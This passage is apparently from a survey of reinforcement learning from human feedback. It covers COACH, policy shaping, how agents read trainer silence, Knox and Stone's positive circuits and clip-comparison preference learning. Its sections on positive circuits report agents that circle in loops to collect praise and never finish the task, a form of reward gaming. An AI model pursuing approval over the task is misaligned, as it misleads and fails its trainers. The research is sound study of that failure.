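COACH handles the trainer's delay by shifting each signal back a fixed number of steps. On a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, MacGlashan and colleagues used six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. An eligibility trace then spreads the signal over earlier actions. The trace is a running sum of past gradients that the agent multiplies by λ at each step, so older actions count for less. With λ = 0.95, an action loses half its weight in under half a second. The robot's trainer also had a stronger signal, +4, with λ = 0.9999. The weight then takes nearly four minutes to halve, so one signal can reinforce a whole sequence of actions.

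### COACH against TAMER and Q-learning

MacGlashan and colleagues compared the three algorithms on an 8-by-5 grid, with a row of squares to avoid between the start and the goal. A program gave feedback in one of three styles: the task's own rewards, which are 0 on most steps; +1 whenever the action matched an optimal policy; or the exact advantage. They ran each combination 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
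|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace; reasonable but slower than Q-learning with one |
| +1 for correct actions | Performed poorly | Learned well, slightly ahead of COACH | Learned well |
| Advantage | Mostly floundered; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best of the three |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, and COACH coped best with the other kinds, which counts in its favour because nobody can be sure how a new trainer will behave. But the program computed the advantages from the agent's actual policy, which no person can see. The version of TAMER was also unusual. It acted at random a fifth of the time, and its update added each signal to a running total, whereas Knox and Stone's agent moves a prediction towards the signal.

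Shah and colleagues later found that COACH has a flaw. Its update leaves out the discount factor, so the agent behaves as if γ were 1. Suppose one route gives a reward of 4 now and 10 on the next step, and another gives only 10 now. The first is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH steers the agent towards it whatever γ is. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. They prove that E-COACH converges, though possibly to a local optimum, whether the feedback consists of task rewards, right/wrong labels or advantages.

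In their own test, on a 10-by-10 grid with simulated feedback, TAMER again did badly with task rewards and had difficulty with advantages. Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, including the labels for correct actions that it had failed with in 2017. The results may disagree partly because of how episodes end. Shah and colleagues' argument for Q-learning assumes an endless series of labels, so an agent can lower its total only by choosing a wrong action. If reaching the goal ends the series, as it did in the 2017 grid, the agent can get a higher total by avoiding the goal.

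### When praise weakens a behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH and TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, and one of them acted as the trainer. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a pink ball or hiding from it, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that built on earlier training, such as going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. Learning how to respond to the cylinder erased part of what it had learned about the ball.

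They then showed that praise could do harm. They used many rapid presses to train a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer praised it with a single press, and it drove forward. One press was less than TAMER predicted, so the prediction for staying fell below the prediction for moving. With COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely.

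Treating signals as scores has this weakness, but whether it appears depends on the trainer. Someone who always pressed once for a good action would not have caused it. The trainer in this study knew how both algorithms worked and deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved, which suits COACH.

### Deep COACH

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to a neural network that learns from Minecraft images. As in Deep TAMER, the feedback trains only two small layers on top of a frozen image encoder. The agent stores each feedback signal with a window of up to ten steps that led to it, and keeps training on random samples of these windows.

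Arumugam and colleagues also had to keep the policy from favoring one action so strongly that feedback could barely change it. If a policy stores one preference per action, the COACH update changes the preference for the chosen action by α · f · (1 − π(s, a)). When the agent takes an action 99% of the time, each signal changes that preference by only a hundredth of α. With two actions and a step size of 0.1, the trainer would have to press "bad" about 500 times to bring the probability down to 50%. They saw the original COACH get stuck repeating one action regardless of feedback, though they suspected that the size of the image input was the cause. Deep COACH adds a large entropy bonus, which keeps the probabilities nearly equal. Since the agent always takes the most probable action, a few presses can then change what it does.

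Two of the authors served as trainers. In 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 signals, they taught the agent to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it often stopped while patrolling, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. There were five trials of one task and three of the other, and the trainers had designed one of the algorithms, so these results are weak evidence of how ordinary trainers would fare.

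Stored signals also fit poorly with the interpretation of feedback as advantage. If "good" means better than the agent's usual behavior at the time, a signal goes out of date as that behavior improves. Deep COACH corrects for changes in how likely the agent is to take the action, but not for changes in the standard the trainer judged it against.

### Evidence that the action is right

In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed treating each signal as a fallible statement about which action is correct. Their method assumes that the trainer knows the right action and that each signal is accurate with probability C. Let Δ be the number of "good" signals for an action minus the number of "bad" ones. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong before any feedback, the probability that it is right is

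P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, P is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Each extra "good" multiplies the odds by C / (1 − C), which here is 4, so two "good" signals give odds of 16 to 1. Three "good" signals and one "bad" give the same result. If C is 0.5, the trainer is guessing and P stays at one half. If C is 0.55, two "good" signals raise P only to 0.60.

The agent also learns from environment reward. For each action, it multiplies the probability that the action is best according to reward by the probability according to feedback. Suppose the agent estimates from reward a 30% chance that moving right is best and a 70% chance that moving left is, while the feedback gives 94% and 6%. The products are about 0.28 and 0.04, so after rescaling them to sum to 1, the agent moves right 87% of the time. In a state without feedback, it uses only the estimates from reward.

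Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated trainer. They scored the results on a scale where 0 means learning without a trainer. When the trainer commented on every action and was always right, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best method that turned signals into numerical rewards scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the trainer commented half the time with 80% accuracy, policy shaping still scored higher in Frogger (0.22 to 0.09) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 to 0.25).

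The designer has to estimate C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 removed almost all the benefit of the feedback. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) replaced the simulated trainer with 26 volunteers, whom they expected to do worse. On two Pac-Man boards, agents averaged 462 and 413 points with the volunteers' feedback, 444 and 372 with the simulated trainer's, and 426 and 354 with no feedback. The simulated trainer's feedback was based on only one winning strategy and marked down good moves outside it, while people accepted several ways of winning.

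The set-up suited policy shaping. The volunteers judged recorded games in which Pac-Man paused after each move, so it was clear which action each signal referred to, and the recorded player didn't learn from the feedback. With a live agent, people may praise a roundabout route because it is better than the agent's earlier attempts, and it then takes ten "bad" signals to cancel ten early "good" ones. The formula also treats every signal as independent, although Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misjudges a move once is likely to misjudge it again.

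### What silence means

Trainers give no signal on many steps, so how an agent treats silence can matter as much as how it treats praise. Suppose an agent estimates the signal for each action, starting at 0 with a step size of 0.2, and counts praise as 1 and silence as 0. The trainer praises the right action ten times, which raises its estimate to 0.89. She also praises a wrong action once by mistake, which raises that estimate to 0.2. Satisfied with the agent, she then stops giving feedback. Each time the agent repeats the right action without praise, the estimate for that action falls by 20%. After seven repetitions it is down to 0.19, and the agent switches to the wrong action.

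Like TAMER, COACH and policy shaping avoid this by changing nothing when the trainer is silent. But silence can also carry information. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues identified four training styles, according to whether people responded to more than half of the agent's correct actions and to more than half of its incorrect ones. A longer account by Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, gives the number of training sessions in each style:

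| Style | After a correct action | After an incorrect action | Silence suggests | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually "good" | Usually "bad" | Little | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Usually "good" | Usually silence | A wrong action | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually "bad" | A right action | 6 |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | Little | 3 |

Suppose a reward-focused trainer misjudges 10% of actions, stays silent after 10% of those she thinks are correct, and stays silent after 90% of those she thinks are incorrect. The chance of silence is 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18 after a correct action and 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.82 after an incorrect one. If the action was equally likely to be correct or incorrect, one silence lowers the probability that it was correct from 50% to 18%. With a punishment-focused trainer whose two silence rates are swapped,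 one silence would raise that probability to 82%.

Loftin and colleagues tested two algorithms based on this model by asking people to train a virtual dog to chase rats out of a field. The first, SABL, assumes a balanced style. It learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for an agent that averaged numerical signals and ignored silence, and 19% for one that counted silence as 0. Since silence carries no information under a balanced style, SABL's lead must have come from how it treats explicit signals. The second algorithm, I-SABL, infers the trainer's style from situations where it has already learned the right action. In a study with amateur dog trainers, who tended to be reward-focused, it learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL.

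These are good results with real trainers, but each move in the task was independent of the others, and exactly one of four directions was right. The results from the Pac-Man volunteers, who were silent 30% of the time, seem to point the other way. Cederborg and colleagues found that their agents learned best by treating silence as "good", even when the researchers had told people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. They caution that the recorded moves were better than random, so treating every move as good would have helped an agent somewhat.

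The meaning of silence can also change within a session. A reward-focused trainer may be silent early on because the agent is wrong, and later because the agent no longer needs praise. An agent that keeps treating silence as evidence of a mistake would then unlearn good behaviour. With the error rates above, five silent repetitions outweigh three "good" signals.

### Praise for what comes next

Under all four readings, a signal refers to something the agent has already done. But in Thomaz and Breazeal's 2006 study, Sophie's Kitchen, people teaching a simulated agent to bake a cake also used reward to guide its future actions. Loftin and colleagues summarise the result by saying that people gave reward in anticipation of good actions, instead of judging what the agent had just done.

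Suppose the agent puts a bowl down in the wrong place and turns towards the flour, and the trainer presses "good" to encourage it to pick the flour up. TAMER raises the score for putting the bowl there, COACH makes the agent more likely to repeat the mistake, and policy shaping treats the press as evidence that the bowl belongs there. A better model of the trainer's reaction time would not help, because she is encouraging an action that hasn't happened yet.

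Knox, Breazeal and Stone later designed an algorithm that can use feedback meant for future actions. According to Cederborg and colleagues, Thomaz and Breazeal instead changed the interface, adding a separate button for motivating the agent. People then used the ordinary reward less often as encouragement, and the agent learned better.

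## Why can an agent win more approval and do the task worse?

An agent can predict its trainer's feedback well, receive plenty of praise, and still never finish the task. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, called this the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is a loop of behaviour that returns the agent to where it started and earns more praise than punishment each time round. If the agent adds up future feedback, repeating the loop can be worth more than reaching the goal, because the praise stops once the task is finished.

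### Trainers praise more than they punish

Knox and Stone reexamined the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 of them on Tetris and 19 on Mountain Car. Over a whole session, 45 of the 46 gave more positive feedback than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Knox and Stone call this tendency reward positivity. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more positive feedback than negative.

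Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen study shows the same pattern, with 69.8% of the signals positive. Even in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was generally at its worst, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive signals than negative. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) still treats this positive bias as a problem for robots that learn through TAMER.

A trainer's tendency to give mostly positive rewards does no harm to a myopic agent, which compares only the immediate rewards for its actions. If the trainer gives 3 points for the right move and 1 for a wrong one, the agent makes the right move. The problem arises when an agent counts future rewards too and can collect more points by repeating the wrong move.

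### A loop worth 50 and a goal worth 17

The shortest route to the goal in the 30-square grid has 19 moves. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for each move along it, and the agent can also walk round a small loop near the start, where praise and punishment average 0.5 a step. Circling forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − γ). The route is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁸, which equals (1 − γ¹⁹) / (1 − γ).

| γ | Circling for ever | Walking to the goal | The agent |
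|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Walks to the goal |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 | Walks to the goal |
| 0.9 | 5 | 8.6 | Walks to the goal |
| 0.99 | 50 | 17.4 | Circles |
| 1 | Infinite | 19 | Circles |

The two returns are equal when γ¹⁹ is 0.5, which means a γ of about 0.964. Above that, the agent circles even though each step of the loop earns half as much reward as a step towards the goal. At a γ of 0.99, the trainer could in principle make the goal worth more than the loop by rewarding the final move more heavily, but that would take about 40 key presses for that one move. At a γ of 1, no number of presses would be enough.

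The table applies when the loop is near the start and the agent loses reward by turning back to it. If the agent can circle just short of the goal, a γ of 0.9 is already too high, because the last move earns 1 and the loop is worth 5. A safe value of γ therefore depends on where the loops are, which nobody knows before training starts.

Designers kept γ low for human feedback before anyone described the problem. With environment rewards, γ is rarely below 0.9. With human feedback, Cobot used 0.7, Thomaz and Breazeal used 0.75, and two other groups used 0.9. The only published system with a higher value used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so it still heavily discounted feedback more than a few seconds away. Knox and Stone were the first to point out this pattern, and they used positive circuits to explain why low values were sensible.

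### Nineteen trainers, nineteen failures

Their first test used recorded feedback from the 19 people who had each trained a Mountain Car agent. They fitted a separate reward model to each person's feedback, froze the models, and had a reinforcement learning algorithm maximise the predicted feedback at 15 values of γ. Each agent made 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps.

At γ = 1, the car never reached the flag in the last 500 attempts with any of the 19 models, which is the worst possible performance. At γ = 0.99, the same was true for 18 of the models. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted feedback per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched the agents for five of the models, and each agent repeated roughly the same circuit of positions and speeds until time ran out.

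Many of these agents drove well at first. Their performance held for a period that varied by model, then collapsed within a few hundred attempts, so a researcher who stopped early would have reported a success.

A reasonable objection to this test was that the 19 trainers had been teaching myopic agents, and their feedback suited that kind of learner. A trainer who saw the car rolling back and forth for minutes might well have stopped praising it.

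### The same test with trainers watching

To answer the objection, Knox and Stone needed an agent that planned ahead while a person was training it. They built one from two standard parts and called it VI-TAMER. TAMER fits the reward model, Ĥ, to the key presses. Value iteration, a method that works out the value of every state from a known map of the task, then updates each square s in turn:

V(s) ← the highest, over all actions a, of Ĥ(s, a) + γ · V(the square that a leads to)

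The agent sweeps through all 30 squares every 20 milliseconds, so a new key press changes its plans within a few moves. At each move it takes the action with the highest total. With γ = 0, VI-TAMER is the same as TAMER.

Knox and Stone recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to teach a robot frog to find water as fast as possible, and promised 25% more pay to the trainers of the better half of the robots. Each trainer first steered the frog to the water by hand and did a practice session. Knox and Stone randomly assigned each trainer's robot one of five discount factors (γ). Training stopped when the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After removing incomplete records and people who gave almost no feedback, they had 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 trainers at γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1, respectively.

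Success fell as γ rose. Knox and Stone show the rates in a chart, and their significance tests are consistent with these counts of agents that reached the water all five times: 10 of 10 at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9, and 1 of 7 at 1. The difference from the myopic group (γ = 0) was significant at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) and 0.9 (p = 0.03), but not at 0.7 (p = 0.44). The groups were small, so it is unclear whether a moderate value such as 0.7 does any harm.

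After training, Knox and Stone searched the 42 reward models for positive circuits and found at least one in 35 of them (83%). Those 35 agents would have circled for ever if they had maximised undiscounted feedback. Half of the trainers who gave more punishment than praise overall still left a positive circuit. The seven who left none had all given less than 0.63 points of praise for each point of punishment.

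At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than all the agents that did. An agent tries to maximise the reward it gets from its trainer, so it stays in the grid when a generous trainer makes staying rewarding.

Trainers adjusted their feedback to the agent's behavior. All ten trainers at γ = 0 gave mostly positive feedback, while most trainers at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 gave mostly negative feedback. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly reacted to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. Some people can evidently find a strategy that suits a far-sighted agent, but most did not within a few minutes of training.

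### Making the goal a way back to the start

Both experiments used episodic tasks. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone (2013) switched to the continuing version of the grid, where feedback keeps adding up after the frog returns to the start.

In the worked example, the agent can now earn 1 point per step forever by repeatedly walking to the goal. At γ = 0.99, this gives a discounted return of 100, twice that of the loop.

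To see why this helps in general, suppose a generous trainer adds the same constant c to every signal. In a task that never ends, this adds c / (1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so their order doesn't change. In a task that ends at the goal, it adds more to policies that take longer, and most to those that never arrive. Real trainers don't add an exact constant, so a task that never ends doesn't guarantee success. With γ close to 1, the agent in effect maximises average reward per step, so the trainer has to make sure that doing the task earns more per step than any other behaviour. That is still much easier than making sure that no loop of actions earns a positive total reward.

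Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with about twice as many trainers per group. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the goal five times, the best result of any group, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. The weaker result at γ = 1 is unsurprising because infinite reward totals don't give the agent a sound way to compare policies. No two groups differed significantly, though the difference between 0.99 and 1 was borderline (p = 0.06). Praise was also no longer associated with failure, and for γ of 0.9 and below, more positive trainers had more successful agents.

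Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful case of an agent learning from human feedback while giving real weight to the distant future. They then repeated the 0.99 condition with new trainers, and the agents did at least as well.

### What the far-sighted agents had learned

γ = 0 works in both versions of the task, so the case for a higher γ depends on what the agent has learned by the end of training. Knox and Stone tested this in two ways on the agents that had reached the goal five times.

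In the first test, each agent started from ten squares off the best route, some of which it might never have visited. Of the 19 agents trained with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten squares within 100 steps. Agents trained with lower discount factors did so less often. The comparison is imperfect because agents with different discount factors may have visited different parts of the grid during training.

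Then they put an obstacle on the best route, two squares below the goal. The agents' reward models had no information about how a trainer would judge a move into it. Nine of the 19 agents trained at γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal, as did one of 14 at 0.9 and one of 12 at 1. None of the myopic agents, trained at 0.7 or 0, found one.

The trainer can teach a myopic agent moves but not a goal, so when an obstacle blocks the route, she has to teach a new one. A far-sighted agent can learn that one square is worth reaching and work out the moves from its map. It might even find a better route than any its trainer had in mind, although Knox and Stone only hoped for this and didn't demonstrate it.

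A high γ makes it possible for a trainer to convey a goal but doesn't ensure that she will. If she gives +1 for every move she would have made herself and −1 for every other move, her feedback describes a policy whatever γ is. Many of the trainers said they gave feedback in roughly this way.

### The trouble comes back in larger tasks

VI-TAMER sweeps through every state, which isn't feasible in large tasks. Most reinforcement learning algorithms in such tasks mainly update states the agent has just visited or could soon reach. Knox and Stone therefore built a second version of their agent, aVI-TAMER, which repeatedly simulates 40-step routes from its current square and updates only the squares on those routes. They compared the two versions at γ = 0.99 in the continuing task, with 22 trainers for VI-TAMER and 19 for aVI-TAMER.

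The local planner did much worse. It took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, against 70 for VI-TAMER, and far fewer of its agents went on to reach the goal ten times. It also made fewer updates per move, a median of 589 against 4,800. Knox and Stone doubt this explains much of the difference, since four times as many updates would have let the agent plan less than one move further ahead.

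They blame reward positivity again, but describe a different mechanism. The value of every square starts at 0. Praise raises the values of the squares around the agent, while squares it hasn't reached or imagined stay at 0. The agent therefore keeps returning to familiar squares, and the updates there raise their values further. The trainer can't praise moves near the goal, because the agent never gets close enough to make them. In maps of the learned values, many distant squares still had their original value of 0, which supports this account.

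The standard way to make an agent explore more is to start with high values, so that unvisited squares look attractive. Knox and Stone see two problems with doing this here. The agent would try nearly everything, including moves the trainer had just punished, and she would conclude that her feedback had no effect. The reward model also changes with every key press. If the agent resets its values to the high starting point after each change, it loses what it has learned, and if it sets them only once, the effect soon wears off. In their 2014 article, they suggest a milder approach, such as starting from an estimate of the average feedback, but they didn't test it.

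With a local planner, agents reached the goal about equally often in the continuing and episodic versions of the grid task. Good behaviour may have lasted better in the continuing version, where 4 of the 11 agents that completed a perfect run early on later relapsed, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version. One would expect this difference if trainers become more generous once the agent succeeds, but there were too few agents to be sure it is real (p = 0.09).

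The results in Mountain Car were slightly more encouraging. Knox and Stone reused the 19 frozen reward models and made that task continuing too, with an algorithm that updated only the states it passed through. At γ = 0.99, the car reached the flag 153 steps sooner on average than in the episodic version. Performance was still best at γ = 0.7, fell steadily above that, and was especially poor above 0.9. The car was about eight steps faster at γ = 0.7 than at γ = 0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

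### A pit that is closer than the goal

In the episodic grid, trainers can teach a far-sighted agent to reach the goal simply by punishing every move. The agent then looks for the quickest way to end the episode, and the only way to end it is to reach the goal. Some trainers in the high-γ groups seem to have drifted towards this approach.

Knox and Stone designed their last experiment so that giving the agent only punishment would fail. They added a black pit that also sent the frog back to the start, and put it closer to the start than the water was. An agent that receives only punishment now heads for the pit. In many real tasks, failing is also quicker than succeeding. For example, it usually takes less time to crash a car than to drive it to its destination.

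Knox and Stone tested both planners in both versions of the task at γ = 0.99, with 14 to 16 trainers in each of the four groups. VI-TAMER in the continuing version did best on all three measures: how many agents reached the goal ten times, how many runs they completed, and how soon they first reached it. Its lead over VI-TAMER in the episodic version and over the local planner in the continuing version was significant at the 5% level in four of the six comparisons.

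Surprisingly, the local planner did better than the thorough one in the episodic version, with more of its agents reaching the goal ten times (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect this was because the local planner was worse at finding positive circuits. When the learning objective rewards the wrong behaviour, improving the algorithm without changing the objective may make the results worse.

### Loops without any bias towards praise

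Knox and Stone traced positive circuits to trainers who praise too much. Later experiments by psychologists suggest that the cause goes deeper.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to help train dogs to walk along a path into a house and keep out of the garden. The yard was a grid of nine tiles. In each trial, a different dog made one move, and the participant responded on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). Adding up a participant's responses gives the total a dog would earn on any route. One six-move route goes up the path, along it towards the house, down through the garden and back to the start. A dog would earn +1.20 on average for this route, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants.

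Yet *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports that rewards and punishments balanced almost exactly across all responses. The loop earns more reward than punishment because four of its six moves are correct where they occur. A trainer who rewards each correct move and punishes each wrong one will therefore create such loops without favouring praise. Another large group, 16 of the 39 trainers, rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house. With those trainers, a dog could earn praise by pacing back and forth.

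People may fail to correct a learner that exploits their feedback. Ho and colleagues ran three studies, each with 180 participants, in which people trained a virtual dog or child over ten short "days". Four of the six learning algorithms maximised total feedback, while the other two treated each signal as evidence about which action was correct. People taught the whole task to the learners that treated feedback as evidence. The feedback maximisers learned to stay on the path, but most then remained there and never went into the house.

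A simulated trainer could teach the task to all six algorithms, so the task itself was not at fault. This trainer gave a large reward for entering the house, nothing for correct steps along the way, and punishment for going backwards or into the garden. The human trainers didn't move towards that strategy. They praised the feedback maximisers for intermediate steps at least as much as they praised the other learners. As in the pit experiment, the weaker maximisers often seemed to learn the task better. In the first study, agents that planned from a map did worse than agents that learned by trial and error, and agents with high starting values did worse than agents that started from 0. The second result is another reason to be wary of optimistic starting values as a fix.

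This seems to contradict Knox and Stone, whose trainers became more negative as γ rose, but both findings can be right. An agent that wanders gives its trainer more to punish, which makes the feedback more negative overall, but the trainer may still praise each good step as before, and that praise makes the loop rewarding.

People do give less praise if the learner keeps succeeding. According to the 2015 account, when a dog followed a script and improved over several days, 24 of 37 people still gave feedback on the eighth day that made the six-move loop earn a net positive reward. In a longer version with seven consecutive perfect days, the average value of the loop fell to about zero, and rewards for correct steps shrank but did not vanish. This helps an agent that has already mastered the task, but a feedback maximiser caught in a loop never masters it.

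### Other ways out

The most direct alternative is to treat feedback as a comment on behaviour instead of adding it up. TAMER, COACH and policy shaping all do this, and MacGlashan and colleagues cite positive circuits as one reason to. Ho and colleagues' results support them, since people could teach only the learners that treated feedback this way.

A cruder remedy is to let the trainer punish but not praise. Knox and Stone reject it because it works only if every way of ending the task is good, and the pit is a counterexample. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* adds that people use praise and punishment differently, so dropping praise loses information and may make complex tasks harder to teach. The survey notes that this needs more research.

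A demonstration can also give the agent some information about the goal before feedback begins. In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019), a TAMER agent learns a reward function from a person's demonstration and then refines it with feedback. At every discount factor tested, it needed fewer steps than ordinary TAMER to find the best policy, and the gap was widest at 0.99. This fits the account of local planning above, in which the agent fails because it has learned nothing about the squares near the goal.

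The same problem can arise when the reward comes from a source other than button presses. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the reward function is learned from people's comparisons, and a badly learned one could produce a policy under which the episode never ends. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the same looping in agents that learn by imitation when all their rewards are positive.

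Knox and Stone's advice on choosing γ still looks sound. If a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, the agent should either learn myopically or treat the task as continuing. They recommend myopic learning for practical use because an agent has to plan locally in any task of realistic size, and their continuing version worked well only when the agent didn't have to plan locally. All their live experiments used variants of one small grid and a two-key interface, and they say that other instructions, interfaces or tasks might change the results. A designer who tries a high γ should check how often the agent finishes the task as well as how much approval it collects, because the two often moved in opposite directions in these experiments.

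## How do agents learn from comparisons between clips of behaviour?

In preference learning, the trainer watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. She doesn't have to score either clip or keep up with the agent in real time. A generous trainer also can't praise everything, because choosing one clip means rejecting the other. Most later work builds on the system in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017).

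### From two clips to a policy

The agent starts with an untrained policy and an untrained reward model. Training then repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, out of the recorded behaviour.
3. The trainer picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers that she can't tell. The program discards the "can't tell" answers.
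4. The program fits the reward model to the stored answers.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that it earns more predicted reward, which produces new behaviour to compare.

The steps in this system ran in parallel, so the agent kept practising while the trainer compared clips. The trainer saw less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and the reward model scored the rest.

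TAMER also fits a reward model, but it chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. An agent trained on clip comparisons maximises predicted reward over the long run, with a discount factor γ of 0.99 for Atari games and 0.995 for simulated robots. The trainer can therefore prefer the clip in which a robot moves further without knowing which joint movements caused it.

The reward model needs new comparisons throughout training because the agent keeps reaching situations that the earlier comparisons didn't cover. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons from clips of the untrained agent and the rest at a gradually falling rate during training. When they collected every comparison at the start instead, the agents did poorly.

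### One comparison in numbers

The reward model assigns a number, r̂, to each step. Let R(A) be the sum of these numbers over clip A, and R(B) the sum over clip B. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests, turns the two sums into a probability that the trainer prefers A:

P(A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The predicted probability that a person prefers one clip depends only on the difference between the two clips' sums. It is 50% if the sums are equal, 73% if that clip's sum is higher by 1 and 95% if it is higher by 3. The difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in the same way.

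To fit the model, the program minimises a loss, added up over all the comparisons:

loss = −[μ(A) · ln P(A) + μ(B) · ln P(B)]

If the trainer chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5.

Suppose each clip has three steps, and the model predicts a total reward of 1 for A and 2 for B. It therefore gives A a 27% chance of being preferred. The trainer picks A, so the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. The correction to each step's predicted reward is proportional to the probability the model gave to B, 0.73. With a step size of 0.1, and if each prediction can change independently, the prediction for every step in A rises by 0.073 and the prediction for every step in B falls by 0.073. The totals become 1.22 and 1.78, A's chance rises to 36%, and the loss falls to 1.01.

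All three steps in A gain equally, even if the trainer chose the clip only for its last step. This is the credit assignment problem again, though without the uncertainty about the trainer's reaction time. The model has to learn to separate good steps from their neighbours by training on many different clips that contain them.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which stops the model from overreacting to an occasional slip.

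### What comparisons leave open

Adding 1 to the predicted reward for every step raises the total for each 25-step clip by 25, so the difference between two such clips stays the same. Comparisons therefore can't show whether an ordinary step is worth −1 or +1.

That matters whenever the agent can end an episode early, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) explain in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. If the reward model learns +1 per step in a grid where each step should give -1, the agent does best by never reaching the goal. A bias towards praise caused the same problem when trainers gave feedback by button press, but here it can arise without that bias. In episodic grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that this kind of learning did extremely badly without a correction, with both real and simulated trainers.

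The usual remedy is a fixed horizon, where every episode lasts the same number of steps whatever the agent does. Every policy then collects the extra constant equally often. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their robot tasks and hid them from the agent in Atari games. Their reason, however, was that an ending gives the agent information about the task that should come only from the trainer.

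Comparisons also convey the order of outcomes better than their size. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A perfectly consistent trainer who judges clips by their outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so her answers don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. A less consistent trainer's answers provide more information, because the Bradley–Terry model can estimate the size of a difference from how often she picks the worse clip.

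### Robots that learn from 700 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues first tried eight simulated robot tasks, including a simple pole-balancing task. They gave contractors a short description of each task, such as moving to the right as fast as possible, and collected 700 comparisons per task. These agents never saw the environment reward, which the researchers used only to measure their performance. As baselines, the researchers trained some agents on the choices of a simulated trainer, which always picked the clip with the higher environment reward, and others directly on that reward.

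The agents nearly matched those trained on the environment reward after 700 comparisons, and slightly outperformed them on average after 1,400 simulated comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which makes the task easier to learn.

Human comparisons were between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones, depending on the task. But on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked clearly better. The instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which guided the agent better than the small bonus for staying upright in the built-in reward.

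These human results are less reliable than the simulated ones. Each comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs. One of the researchers, rather than a contractor, judged two of the eight tasks. The researchers had also removed the penalty for using large forces from the robots' rewards, since nobody can see a force in a video. That was a fair choice for testing the method, but it means the trainers could see everything that counted towards the reward.

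### Atari games and 5,500 comparisons

The Atari results were more mixed. Contractors played each game for five minutes, then compared clips of about 1.7 seconds, making 5,500 comparisons per game. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score on the screen so the agent couldn't read it.

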